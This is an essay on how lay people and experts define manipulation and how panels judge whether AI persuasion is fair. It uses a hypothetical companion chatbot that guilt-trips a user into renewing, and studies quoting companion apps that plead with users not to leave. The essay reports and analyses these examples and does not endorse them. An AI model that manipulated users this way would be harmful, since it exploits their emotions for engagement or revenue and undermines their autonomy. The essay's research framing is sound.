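# Lay and expert concepts of manipulation, and how they change verdicts on AI persuasion

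## What a panel is asked when it judges persuasion

Manipulation is a kind of influence that people usually distinguish from both honest argument and force or threats. It is harder to separate from argument. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that experts often distinguish manipulation, which moves someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, from *rational persuasion*, which relies on honest reasons and evidence that the other person can examine. They add that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice. This matters more now that hundreds of millions of people read AI-generated text every day and some of that text changes what they believe or buy. Companies, regulators and researchers who want to know whether an AI system persuaded someone fairly can show the conversation to people who took no part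 in it and ask them.

### One conversation, two readers

Suppose a man called Martin has paid for a year of an AI companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend. He tells the chatbot he is thinking of letting the subscription lapse because he hardly opens the app any more. It replies, "I want you to renew, and yes, I'm trying to make you feel guilty. You talked to me every night in March, when your dad was dying. Now you feel better and you're dropping me." Martin says that's fair enough and pays for another year. The price was on the screen, and the part about March is true.

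Two people read the transcript. Ruth calls it manipulation, because the app appealed to Martin's guilt and gave him no reason to think the subscription was worth having. Omar finds it tacky but not manipulative, because the app stated its aim and method in its reply, and Martin could have laughed and cancelled. If asked what happened, Ruth and Omar would give the same account.

Martin is invented, but companion apps do send messages like this. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a simulated user say goodbye 1,200 times to six popular companion apps. They judged 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps to be emotionally manipulative; the sixth, a wellness app, produced none. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, as in "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need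 you!"

### Why outsiders judge

Martin, the obvious person to ask, has already answered "fair enough," but he would probably have said that whether the message gave him a good reason to renew or merely worked on him. In the second case, he would endorse the renewal because the message had worked.

There is some evidence that users' approval is a poor guide to whether a conversation with an AI could distort their judgment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could leave users with distorted beliefs, with value judgments that were not really theirs, or with actions at odds with their own values. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such effects received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This is not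 quite a finding about manipulation, and it covers only users who left feedback. Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people may simply like to defer. Users' own accounts are still useful, since some who had sent messages drafted by the AI later expressed regret, with phrases like "it wasn't me", though such regret comes late and may not come at all.

An outsider has not been through the persuasion and has no purchase to justify, but also knows less. Ruth and Omar cannot tell how much those nights in March meant to Martin. Someone who reads a transcript without that background, and with the question of manipulation already in mind, may find it more calculating than the conversation felt.

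A *panel* is a group of people who judge whether persuasion they did not experience was legitimate. A *verdict* is the panel's finding on whether a piece of persuasion was manipulative. A lay assessor is a panel member with no training in ethics, persuasion research or the definition in use. An expert assessor has training in the philosophy of manipulation or the science of persuasion, which are rather different fields.

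Lay people and experts both already judge AI systems for manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind project, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) collected 5,401 labels from crowd-workers, and additional labels from university professors, on whether chatbot replies contained any of eight manipulative cues. They used the labels to check an automated judge, which then scored every model reply in their public-policy experiments, so a very large number of verdicts can depend on a modest number of human labels.

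### Four ways to disagree

Four more terms help in working out what divides Ruth from Omar. A *folk concept* is the pattern in how ordinary people apply a word to cases, whether or not they can define it. An *expert definition* is an explicit statement, by a philosopher or a scientist, of what makes an influence manipulative. Each has an *extension*, the set of cases it applies to, which might include some lies, some flattery, and perhaps Martin's renewal. A *threshold* is how much of a feature an assessor requires before calling a case manipulative.

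Ruth and Omar might differ in their concept of manipulation, their threshold for applying it, their beliefs about how persuasion works, or what they noticed. Any of these differences would produce the same split vote.

Ruth and Omar may disagree because they have different concepts of manipulation. Omar may think manipulation has to be hidden, which is one of several rival expert definitions. On that view, an open guilt trip isn't manipulation, however nasty it is. Ruth may count any influence that presses on feelings instead of giving reasons, in which case the app's guilt trip still counts even though it is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists the guilt trip among everyday tactics that people call manipulation, while acknowledging that not everyone will accept every item. It also counts guilt trips as a difficulty for the hidden-influence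 view, since they are hard not to notice. With these different definitions, Ruth and Omar would still vote differently even if they read Martin's diary and the app's design documents and agreed on every fact.

The exact question the panel is asked matters here. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to guilt as making someone feel that they have done wrong or caused harm, including by failing to act. Ruth and Omar would both say without hesitation that Martin's transcript contains one. They disagree about whether such an appeal belongs on a list of manipulative cues, but the researchers and the professors they consulted had settled that before any rater saw a reply.

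Omar and Ruth may instead share a concept and draw the line in different places. Both might think that pressing on someone's feelings becomes manipulation once the pressure is heavy enough, but Omar sees a few sentences aimed at a grown man as ordinary salesmanship, while Ruth thinks bringing up a dying father is already too much. One way to tell this from a difference of concept is to imagine the app sending the same message every night for a week. If Omar only thought the pressure was too light, he will change his vote at some point. If he thinks manipulation must be hidden, he won't, because the repeated guilt trips are still open.

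A strict assessor and a lenient one can share a concept of manipulation even though they apply it to different cases, just as two people who argue over whether a man of five foot eleven is tall mean the same thing by "tall". The distinction between threshold and concept also matters in practice, because whoever runs the panel can bring thresholds together with a few worked examples, whereas telling Omar to count open guilt trips means telling him to stop using the word as he understands it.

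Panel members who agree on the concept of manipulation and its threshold can still reach different verdicts if they disagree about how persuasion works. Ruth and Omar, for example, might both call an influence manipulative if it overwhelms a person's judgment. Ruth believes that guilt does this to the recently bereaved, while Omar believes that adults shrug off guilt when it comes from software. Their dispute is about psychology, so experiments can inform it. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion bot for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Those who got the reply "I exist solely for you" stayed 42 seconds on average, against 16 seconds for those who got a neutral farewell. Yet guilt did not account for the effect of this or any other tactic. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages, as people told the bot off.

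Omar could cite that result, but he should not rely on it heavily. The participants had known the bot for only fifteen minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to matter less after so short an acquaintance, whereas Martin had known his for a year and had a death in the family. Ruth could also point out that the message held people back, whichever emotion was responsible. Both have reason for caution, because Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, so an assessor can only guess from the look of a tactic whether it overpowered somebody.

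The remaining factor is what a panelist notices. The guilt in Martin's transcript is obvious because it is explicit in the reply. It is easier to miss that the reply never addresses the one reason Martin gave, that he hardly opens the app, and replaces a question about use with one about loyalty. Omar could read every word without noticing this. If Ruth pointed it out, he might decide that something was hidden after all, even though his concept of manipulation hadn't changed.

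Some tactics are easier to spot than others. The five students who labelled each dialogue for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), a study of how well language models detect manipulation, found shaming fairly easy to identify and feigned innocence hard. Pointing out a tactic can also change how people see the system that used it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an AI agent with a concealed and harmful aim. About half of them saw tags on its replies that named the kind of pressure being used, and could open an explanation of the tactic and its motive. They rated the advice 5.55 for bias on a seven-point scale, against 4.30 among people who saw no tags, and thought the agent less ethical. One person who tried an early version had sensed that the agent was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The experiment does not isolate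 the effect of noticing a tactic, because the interface also warned people that the chatbot could be manipulative, which came close to telling them what to conclude. The participants were also users rather than a panel.

Of these four, only the difference in concept is a disagreement about what manipulation is. The other three can arise between people who mean the same thing by the word, and a panel can often reduce them with examples, evidence or a second reading. So a split panel, or a gap between lay and expert assessors, is not by itself evidence that the assessors have different concepts.

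Published agreement figures do not separate the four either. Researchers usually report a coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Students who judged whether dialogues were manipulative for the dataset *MentalManip* (2024) reached 0.596, and *MentalManip* calls the judgment "very subjective". The *SELF-PERCEPT* students reached 0.429. Two of the DISARM project's researchers labelled 100 replies from their own agent and reached between 0.352 and 0.486. The two coders who sorted the companion apps' farewells reached 0.91 or above for every app, but both had co-written the study and had first drawn up the categories from the same replies. Such agreement shows that two people can apply one scheme consistently, but not whether anyone else would have drawn up the same scheme.

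Giving lay raters a definition is not enough to bring their judgments in line with experts'. Akbulut and colleagues gave their lay raters written definitions and examples for each cue, yet on a small sample of difficult replies, agreement between lay raters and experts was −0.046, no better than chance. These replies were mostly edge cases, so agreement on ordinary replies is probably higher. Even so, people who disagree about how much guilt is enough to count, or whether a sentence contains any, will still disagree when given the same definition.

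### How to study a concept

If split votes are poor evidence of what people mean by a word, researchers need another method. The usual one is the *vignette study*, which comes from experimental philosophy, a field that tests philosophers' empirical assumptions with scientific methods. People read a short written case and answer a question about it. The researcher writes several versions that differ in one or a few features, randomly assigns readers to versions, and compares the answers.

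Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, describe an experiment in which Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe told 41 people about a universe where earlier events fix everything that happens later. They asked one group whether anyone in such a universe could be fully responsible for what they do, and 86% said no. The other group read about a man in that universe who burns down his house to kill his family, and only 28% said he was not fully responsible. Nichols and Knobe assigned people to the groups at random, so the gap probably comes from the difference between the abstract question and the concrete story.

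Even a study with a single version can be a useful check on experts. The philosopher Christopher Hill had reported that everyone he asked thought it absurd that a wounded soldier could have a severe pain without feeling it. But when Kevin Reuter and Justin Sytsma gave 57 people a similar story, 70.2% preferred the description in which the soldier has a pain he doesn't feel.

Martin's case is easy to turn into an experiment. One version keeps the reply as it is, and another drops the announcement and disguises the guilt trip as fond reminiscence. A further pair changes what he is about to stop paying for, from an app to his share of his mother's care, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative when what they prefer to do is seriously immoral. Readers then rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agree that the message manipulated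 Martin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the open guilt trip averages 5.0 and the disguised one 6.0. Hiding the tactic makes people more likely to call the message manipulative, but they tend to call the open version manipulative too, so on these numbers the folk concept would not require hiddenness. Reporting only that hiddenness "matters" would leave out this second finding.

Varying one thing at a time is harder with real messages. De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,137 people each read and rated one short farewell exchange with a fictional app. All five tactics scored higher for manipulation than a neutral goodbye. The five messages differ in politeness, neediness and menace all at once, though, so the ratings show which messages people call manipulative but not why. The result also depends on the question asked. People rated "before you go, I want to say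 one more thing" as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye but were no more inclined to quit the app or complain about it, so asking only about complaints would have made that tactic look innocent.

Studies collect judgments about whether a word fits a case, and as Sytsma and colleagues point out, researchers must then infer the concept from those judgments. The judgments also depend on how strictly readers apply the word, what they believe about the facts, and what they notice. Good design controls some of these factors. The story can state that Martin would have cancelled without the message, so readers have to guess less about its effect, and it can describe the tactic explicitly so that nobody overlooks it. Random assignment spreads strict and lenient readers roughly evenly across the versions.

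Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be lay people or experts, so the two groups may differ in strictness and in their beliefs about psychology as well as in their concept of manipulation. How each group's ratings change between versions of the story is therefore more informative than how high they are. If experts are merely stricter, their ratings should be lower than lay ratings by about the same amount on every version. If hiding the guilt raises the experts' ratings sharply but leaves lay ratings unchanged, a difference in concept becomes the better explanation, provided the story specifies the relevant facts and the lay ratings were not already at the top of the scale.

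## How philosophers and persuasion scientists define manipulation

Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, so they should rate the message to Martin as far more manipulative when its guilt trip is disguised than when it is open. Others think the open message is already manipulation and would expect disguising it to make little difference. Measuring how far lay people are from the experts therefore requires choosing an expert definition first.

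*An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) dates the first philosophical papers on the meaning of manipulation to the 1970s and says there were few until the 2000s. One of those early papers, by Joel Rudinow, supplied the usual starting point, which is to contrast manipulation with both persuasion and coercion. But many other kinds of influence are also neither persuasion nor coercion. When you smile at a clerk or dress up for a job interview, you neither argue nor threaten, and hardly anyone would say you were manipulating people. So a definition also has to explain which of these influences are manipulative and which are harmless.

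### Influence the target cannot see

Omar's view has well-known defenders. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Deception is a special case, because planting a false belief is one way to influence someone covertly.

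This view is attractive because it clearly separates manipulation from argument and threats. Someone who argues with you wants you to see the argument, and someone who threatens you needs you to notice the threat. The view also fits the experience of finding out afterwards how someone influenced you and feeling tricked.

Open guilt trips are a problem for definitions that require manipulation to be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels. Her father's method is obvious to everyone, including Janice, but it still looks like manipulation.

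Susser and colleagues anticipated this objection. They suspect that people whose guilt trips are obvious are usually trying to hide them and failing. Such people may be habitually manipulative, but strictly speaking they have manipulated someone only when the target did not notice. That may be true of some fathers, but it doesn't fit Martin's app, which announced that it was trying to make him feel guilty. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, mention another possible response, reclassifying open guilt trips as coercion. But Martin risked only the chatbot's disapproval by cancelling, so "coercion" seems much too strong.

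Klenk also objects that if manipulation must actually stay hidden, then whether a car salesman manipulated a customer depends on how alert the customer was. If the customer sees through the appeal to his pride, it no longer counts as manipulation, even though the salesman did the same thing. This objection does not rest on anyone's reaction to a story. Defenders can reply that the manipulator only has to try to hide the influence, and Susser and colleagues do write that the attempt is central. That reply deals with the alert customer but not with an app that never tried to hide anything.

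### Reason bypassed, or not engaged enough

Ruth complained that the app worked on Martin's feelings and gave him no reason to renew. Her complaint is close to what Cohen thinks is the most popular account of manipulation, that it either bypasses a person's reason or subverts it. To bypass reason is to influence someone without engaging it, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, while to subvert reason is to engage it and make it work badly.

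Taken literally, the bypassing definition is too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would exclude nagging, peer pressure and other everyday tactics, because they leave the target able to deliberate. The definition becomes too broad if bypassing means any influence that works by something other than reasons. Wearing a suit to a job interview would then count as manipulation, as would showing people graphic pictures of what happens to those who text while driving.

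A person can also be wronged while reasoning perfectly well. The philosopher Moti Gorin imagines Jacques, who believes in God and thinks that without God he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments for atheism he can find. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them, and ends his life, as James intended. Nothing impaired Jacques's reasoning, yet Gorin and Cohen both think James manipulated him. If they are right, manipulation doesn't require bypassing or subverting reason.

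Gorin himself defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The persuader may think the other person lacks good reason to comply, have a motive unconnected with that person's reasons, be guided by a reason other than the one that matters, or use a means, such as background music, that doesn't reliably respond to reasons. On this definition James counts as a manipulator, because his motive was money rather than the truth about God. Cohen objects that the definition also counts anyone who gives a discouraged colleague a friendly pat on the shoulder.

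In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) avoids some of this with the word "sufficiently." He proposes that the less an attempt to influence people's choices manages to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" their ability to reflect and deliberate, the more manipulative it is. This makes manipulation a matter of degree. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative, a sign warning of deer clearly isn't, and a vivid pitch for a particular mortgage is borderline. Smiling at a clerk or wearing a good suit need not count as manipulative, because people aren't obliged to give a clerk an argument.

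This definition depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". Cohen objects that only prevailing customs can settle how much reflection is enough, so people need a sense of what counts as manipulation before they can apply the definition. Sunstein himself gives what may be the best counterexample, in a footnote that credits Barnhill. Some judgments, such as being attracted to a person or a food, are properly automatic. A friend who puts you off someone with a few well-chosen images may have manipulated you, even though attraction doesn't call for deliberation.

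Sunstein has since changed his wording. *Defining Manipulation* (2025), a chapter of his book *Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that does not *respect* its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. The definition now depends on whether the persuader treated the other person as someone able to think, rather than on how much thinking the influence called for. In the book, Sunstein also doubts that a single definition will cover all manipulation and promises two quite different accounts.

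He went further in an interview, the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), where he called manipulation "a form of trickery". His example was an open guilt trip, though "trickery" suggests hidden influence. He said that he had worked on the book for fifteen years, that he would be so sad if people didn't like it, and that he had two children and two dogs and didn't know how he would cope. A spoken answer is weak evidence of how he defines manipulation. The chapter fits the example better, because it treats trickery as one common way of failing to respect people's judgment.

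### Mistakes and indifference

The accounts so far mostly describe how an influence works on its target, but others start from the persuader. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026) restates a theory Noggle has been developing since 1996, when he defined manipulative action as the attempt "to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate" the norms that govern them. A belief violates its norm if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it focuses on what matters less. The relevant norms are the ones the persuader accepts, just as lying means saying what the speaker thinks is false.

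This definition handles emotion much better than the bypassing view does. Frightening a friend about a danger you believe is real isn't manipulation, because it improves her grasp of her situation, but frightening her about something you know is harmless is manipulation. A little oddly, the 1996 definition also implies that Janice's father hasn't manipulated her, because he thinks she ought to feel guilty for worrying her parents and so believes he is correcting her emotions.

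Pressure was a bigger gap in this definition. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Mark, a horrible cook who tells his wife, Carola, to eat what he has made or he will hurt himself. Mark just wants her to eat and isn't trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion.

Noggle's 2025 book offers an answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, which Noggle also wrote, he now treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing one of two kinds of mistake. Trickery gives people a faulty mental state, as before. Pressure gets them to choose *akratically*, which means against their own judgment of what is best. The nagged parent who buys the phone knows it is a bad idea but gives in anyway. The new account therefore covers nagging and emotional blackmail as well as misdirection, which the 1996 definition could not easily do.

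This solution is neat, but it assumes that people who give in to pressure do so from weakness of will, or akrasia. People often give in because it is sensible. If Carola believes Mark's threat, she does not show weakness of will by eating a bad lunch, and it is hard to see what mistake she has made. The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether the akrasia claim will convince people.

Cohen thinks a person can be manipulated without making any mistake. In his example, a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father often gives to charity, wants to set an example and feels awkward about buying truffles in front of a poor man, so he gives. He has acted on his own values and made no error, but Cohen says the beggar manoeuvred him like a pawn. This example is less decisive than Jacques, since some readers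 will think the beggar just chose his moment well.

Klenk drops the requirement that the persuader aim at any failing in the other person. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if and only if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. Klenk calls such influence careless in one paper and negligent in another. Mark clearly meets both conditions. So does a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment at all, provided he would have used bad arguments just as readily.

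Indifference is common, though, so this account covers a great deal. A parent who gets a toddler into a coat by turning it into a race is not trying to reveal reasons for wearing coats. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation and suspects it is often permissible. He also accepts that coercion may be a kind of manipulation, whereas Rudinow started by contrasting the two. Anyone who thinks "manipulation" should mean something narrower will count these cases as counterexamples.

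Another of Cohen's cases suggests that the account may also miss some manipulation. Michael has excellent career advice for Rachel and wants her to see why it is good. He is about to follow it himself, but he knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does. So he explains the reasons in a flat, bored voice to keep her from guessing that he plans to follow the advice. Cohen says that Michael is acting manipulatively, and he devised the case as an objection to Gorin. It seems to work against Klenk too, because Michael cares very much that Rachel understands his reasons.

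### Pressure short of coercion

An older approach puts influence on a scale of force, from rational persuasion to coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on informed consent in 1986, describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he should take it, but agrees because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward. They classify such cases, which fall between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver put the upper limit of manipulation at the point where the incentives become so strong that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist.

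The open guilt trip is a central example of manipulation on this approach, although it was a problem for Susser and colleagues' account. Iago is harder to explain. He uses hints and a planted handkerchief to persuade Othello that his wife is unfaithful. Hardly anyone in literature is more manipulative, yet he tricks Othello and hardly pressures him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most writers in this group claim only that pressure is *one* form of manipulation. Iago is not a counterexample to that claim, but the claim doesn't define manipulation.

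### What persuasion scientists count

Philosophers usually use "persuasion" to mean rational persuasion, and treat manipulation as its opposite. Persuasion scientists often use "persuasion" much more broadly. Akbulut and colleagues follow standard works by Robert Gass and John Seiter and by Richard Perloff in using it for any influence directed at changing what someone believes or does, which includes guilt trips and lies. When a scientist uses the word this way, reporting that a chatbot was "persuasive" means that people changed their minds, whether or not the chatbot treated them fairly.

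Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as the part of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. They measure how much people's beliefs and behaviour change, and call this "persuasive efficacy" because manipulative and non-manipulative parts of a conversation may both have contributed to the change.

Their definition doesn't make clear whether an influence must subvert all three to be manipulative. If it must, the message to Martin doesn't count, since it was honest and transparent about its aim. But they list appeals to guilt as a manipulative cue, so presumably damage to autonomy can be enough. They also draw on Susser and colleagues, Klenk, and Noggle, and borrow Noggle's phrase "faulty mental state", though these philosophers disagree about the cases a rater is likely to find difficult.

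Some scientists use "manipulation" even more broadly. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues use it roughly as a synonym for influence, without implying that anything is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this usage may suit a study of how organisms affect one another, but that in ordinary conversation the word usually expresses disapproval.

### Six messages to Martin

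The differences are easier to see when every definition faces the same cases. Suppose that a copywriter at the company behind Martin's app can choose among six ways to get him to renew. (Having a human writer avoids the separate question of whether software can intend anything.)

- A lie: a Portuguese course is coming to the app next month. The company has no such plan.
- An open guilt trip: the message Martin actually received.
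- A flattering joke: "Please stay. The other customers don't get my jokes."
- True but selected facts: a list of the features he uses most, leaving out a cheaper plan that includes all of them.
- A preset default: the renewal box is already ticked, in plain view, and he can untick it.
- A sound argument tailored to him: the writer knows from his chats that he is learning Portuguese for a trip, and shows him, correctly and with nothing relevant left out, that a year of practice on the app costs less than three lessons.

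In the table, "yes" means the message is manipulative by that definition. The table uses the looser form of the bypassing view, which defines manipulation as influence by something other than reasons. Most verdicts come from applying a definition to a case its author did not discuss, so the author might dispute some of them.

| Account | Lie | Open guilt trip | Flattering joke | Selected facts | Preset default | Sound tailored argument |
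|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence: Susser and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | Probably | No |
| Bypassing reason | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reflection not sufficiently engaged: Sunstein | Unclear | Yes | Barely | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Inducing a mistake: Noggle | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Indifference to revealing reasons: Klenk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the writer |
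| Pressure short of coercion | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy: Akbulut and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Probably | No | No |

The accounts do not agree on any of the six. They disagree even about the lie, though lying is usually thought worse than manipulation. The lie about the Portuguese course gives Martin a reason to renew, and he may weigh it with great care. His reasoning works normally on a false premise, so the writer hasn't bypassed it. People who say "bypass *or subvert*" can call the lie manipulation if feeding someone false information counts as subverting their reason. Sunstein's test gives an unclear result because the lie engages Martin's deliberation but also misleads it. The lie would more easily count as manipulation under the newer wording about respect, though Sunstein wants that wording to help keep manipulation distinct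 from deception.

Cohen denies that all lies are manipulation. He imagines a man in a foul mood who is asked the way to the market and, though he knows it, mutters "No clue!" to be left alone. The lie gives the passer-by a false belief, but the man has not got inside the passer-by's head and operated him like a machine, which Cohen considers the mark of manipulation. If Cohen is right, the confident "yes" entries for lying hold only for lies that steer someone towards something.

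The definitions agree most about the guilt trip, which all but the hidden-influence account classify as manipulation. Noggle's "yes" depends on what the copywriter believes, however. She presumably doesn't think a man owes loyalty to a chatbot, so she is trying to produce an emotion she considers misplaced. If she sincerely believed that Martin was treating the chatbot badly, she would not be manipulating him under Noggle's 1996 definition, just as Janice's father was not manipulating Janice.

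Two accounts classify the joke as manipulation, though that seems heavy-handed. On the first, it is manipulation because it influences Martin without giving him a reason to renew. On Klenk's, it is enough that the copywriter chose the joke because jokes sell, regardless of what they reveal. Klenk can accept this result because he doesn't intend the word as a criticism. The joke is a harder case for Noggle. Being charmed has nothing to do with whether the app is worth the money, so a renewal based on charm looks like a small mistake. But so does hiring someone partly for a good suit, and Noggle himself doubts that dressing well for an interview is manipulation.

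On the bypassing view, presenting selected facts is not manipulation, because facts are reasons even when someone has picked them to mislead. The entry for Akbulut and colleagues is "probably" because they count misrepresenting information as a way of manipulating, although their own control group read one-sided information cards. The two cases may differ because leaving out the cheaper plan is worse than merely taking a side.

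Susser and colleagues say that placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, since customers can see the salad but not how its placement affects them. A ticked box could be a hidden influence in the same way, since Martin sees the tick without noticing how much more likely it makes him to leave things as they are. Sunstein, who helped to invent the idea of such "nudges", holds that they are generally not manipulative, and Akbulut and colleagues classify nudging separately from manipulation. Noggle has argued that a nudge is trickery if it works by making an irrelevant feature stand out. Cohen replies that someone with a short lunch break who takes the food in front of him is behaving sensibly. The same reply might apply to Martin if he has more important things to do than study a renewal page.

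The tailored argument is an easy case for most accounts. The tailoring is hidden, since Martin doesn't know why he got this argument and another customer got a different one. But an interest in Portuguese is hardly a vulnerability, and he can check everything in the message. On Klenk's account, the verdict depends on why the copywriter chose the argument, which no reader could see from the transcript. She persuaded Martin if she wanted him to understand why the app was worth having, but if she picked the argument only because it would work, and would have sent the guilt trip had it tested better, she acted manipulatively, even though the message is the same.

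### Whether manipulation has a common core

Some philosophers conclude from disagreements like these that the search for a definition was a mistake. Jongepier and Klenk quote Marcia Baron's remark that manipulation is "too varied" to have core cases, and Kligman and Culver's description of conceptual analysis of manipulation as a "fruitless endeavour". Felicia Ackerman gives the most exact version of the doubt, arguing that "manipulation" has *combinatorial vagueness*, a term from the philosopher William Alston. Several features bear on whether the word applies, including deceptiveness, pressure, playing on non-rational impulses and shrewdness. No single feature is sufficient or always necessary, and no sharp line separates the combinations that suffice from those that don't.

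People who disagree about whether someone is "tall" dispute only the threshold, but manipulation has several dimensions and there is no agreed way to combine them. The guilt trip scores high on pressure and zero on deception, while the selected facts score high on deception and zero on pressure, and the meaning of "manipulative" doesn't determine which is more so.

The simplest way to repair the leading accounts would be to join them with an "or". Rudinow did something like this in 1978, when he defined manipulation as deception or playing on a person's supposed weakness. This kind of definition covers both Iago and the nagging child, but it doesn't explain why people use one word for both, and philosophers have been reluctant to accept that there is no explanation.

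Cohen also argues that people apply definitions of manipulation with the help of a practical grasp they already have. Suppose Dina asks David whether she should go to a party, and he tells her truthfully that she would meet useful people there, while also hoping that she will bring a friend he fancies. Cohen sees no manipulation in that. But if David raises the subject himself, knowing that Dina is interested in him, and gives the same truthful advice with the same hope, it does look manipulative. The cases differ in who started the conversation and what Dina was likely to read into it, and Gorin's conditions include neither.

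The usual reply to the sceptics is that the cases a concept covers need not all share one feature. Ludwig Wittgenstein called this *family resemblance*, since members of a family can look alike because some share a nose and others a chin. On this view, an influence is manipulation if it is similar enough to the clear examples. Jongepier and Klenk maintain, against Baron, that there are clear examples, including Othello's case. Adapting a comparison from Sophie Grace Chappell, they point out that geologists study mountains even though nobody can say exactly where a hill becomes a mountain. Cohen's own theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is similar. He treats manipulation as a cluster of features, united by the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism.

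Family resemblance is a good answer to the claim that "manipulation" means nothing in particular, but it is less useful to a panel. Clear cases like Iago don't need a panel, and asking whether a pre-ticked box or a guilt trip from an app is "enough like the clear examples" gives the assessors little help. Barnhill's advice is more practical. She argues that, for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than naming the feature of an influence that provoked the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable.

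Failed attempts to define manipulation are only weak evidence that a definition is impossible. Cohen himself grants that some vagueness is to be expected with a social phenomenon, so a counterexample need not refute a definition. Noggle still defends a unified account. The Journal of Practical Ethics announced a debate in 2026 in which he and Cohen each set out a position and then responded to the other.

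The evidence on both sides is also rather thin. Philosophers test these definitions against their own reactions to cases such as Janice, Jacques and the beggar. Jongepier and Klenk ask who the "we" is when a philosopher reports what we would say, since the reactions may come from a small, unrepresentative group. They are also wary of surveying lay people instead, because if manipulation is partly a technical concept, a survey may not reveal its nature either.

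There is no single expert concept of manipulation. Experts accept Iago as a manipulator and generally agree that one another's awkward cases are awkward, so they can hardly be talking about entirely different things. But their definitions cover different cases, and they differ on ordinary tactics such as guilt trips, defaults and jokes. Ruth and Omar could each find a philosopher to agree with, so a panel that promises to apply "the expert definition" still has to say which expert's definition it means.

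## What ordinary people call manipulation

Ruth and Omar probably haven't read the philosophers who agree with them. They learned the word "manipulation" as everyone does, by hearing other people use it, and their votes depend partly on that usage. To study how people use the word, some researchers ask them for their own examples of manipulation, and others give them examples to rate.

### Examples people volunteer

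The psychologist Magda Osman has done much of the first kind of work. For one experiment in *Overstepping the boundaries of free choice*, she recruited 399 people online, roughly a hundred each from Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. She told them that the unconscious influences what we do without our knowing how, then asked them to describe a typical context in which they thought someone had used psychological research on the unconscious "to manipulate behaviour".

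Three coders read the answers, drew up separate lists of categories and then agreed on five: marketing, research, therapy, politics and media. Answers about anything else, such as casinos, dating or police tactics, went under "other". Of the 106 people who mentioned advertising, 45% used the word "subliminal" or described something like it.

*Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs* contains Osman's largest collection of examples. This time, 961 people of 46 nationalities, living in 27 countries, were asked about a personal experience in which they suspected unconscious manipulation.

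| | Four-country study | 27-country study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 399 | 961 |
| What they described | A typical context | A personal experience |
| Marketing | 45% | 45% |
| Research | 18% | 11% |
| Media | 4% (social media only) | 11% |
| Politics | 7% | 3% |
| Therapy | 4% (hypnotherapy only) | 2% |

The four-country figures for media, politics and therapy come from *Free Will*, Osman's summary for general readers in The Conversation. It gives the figure for research as 19% rather than 18%.

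These percentages show which examples come to mind first, which may not be where people think manipulation is most common. Someone who believes that politicians manipulate voters every day might still write about a supermarket. Research probably ranks so high in the four-country study because the question mentioned psychological research and respondents were taking part in a psychology experiment. Marketing came to 45% under both questions, so that figure depends less on the wording.

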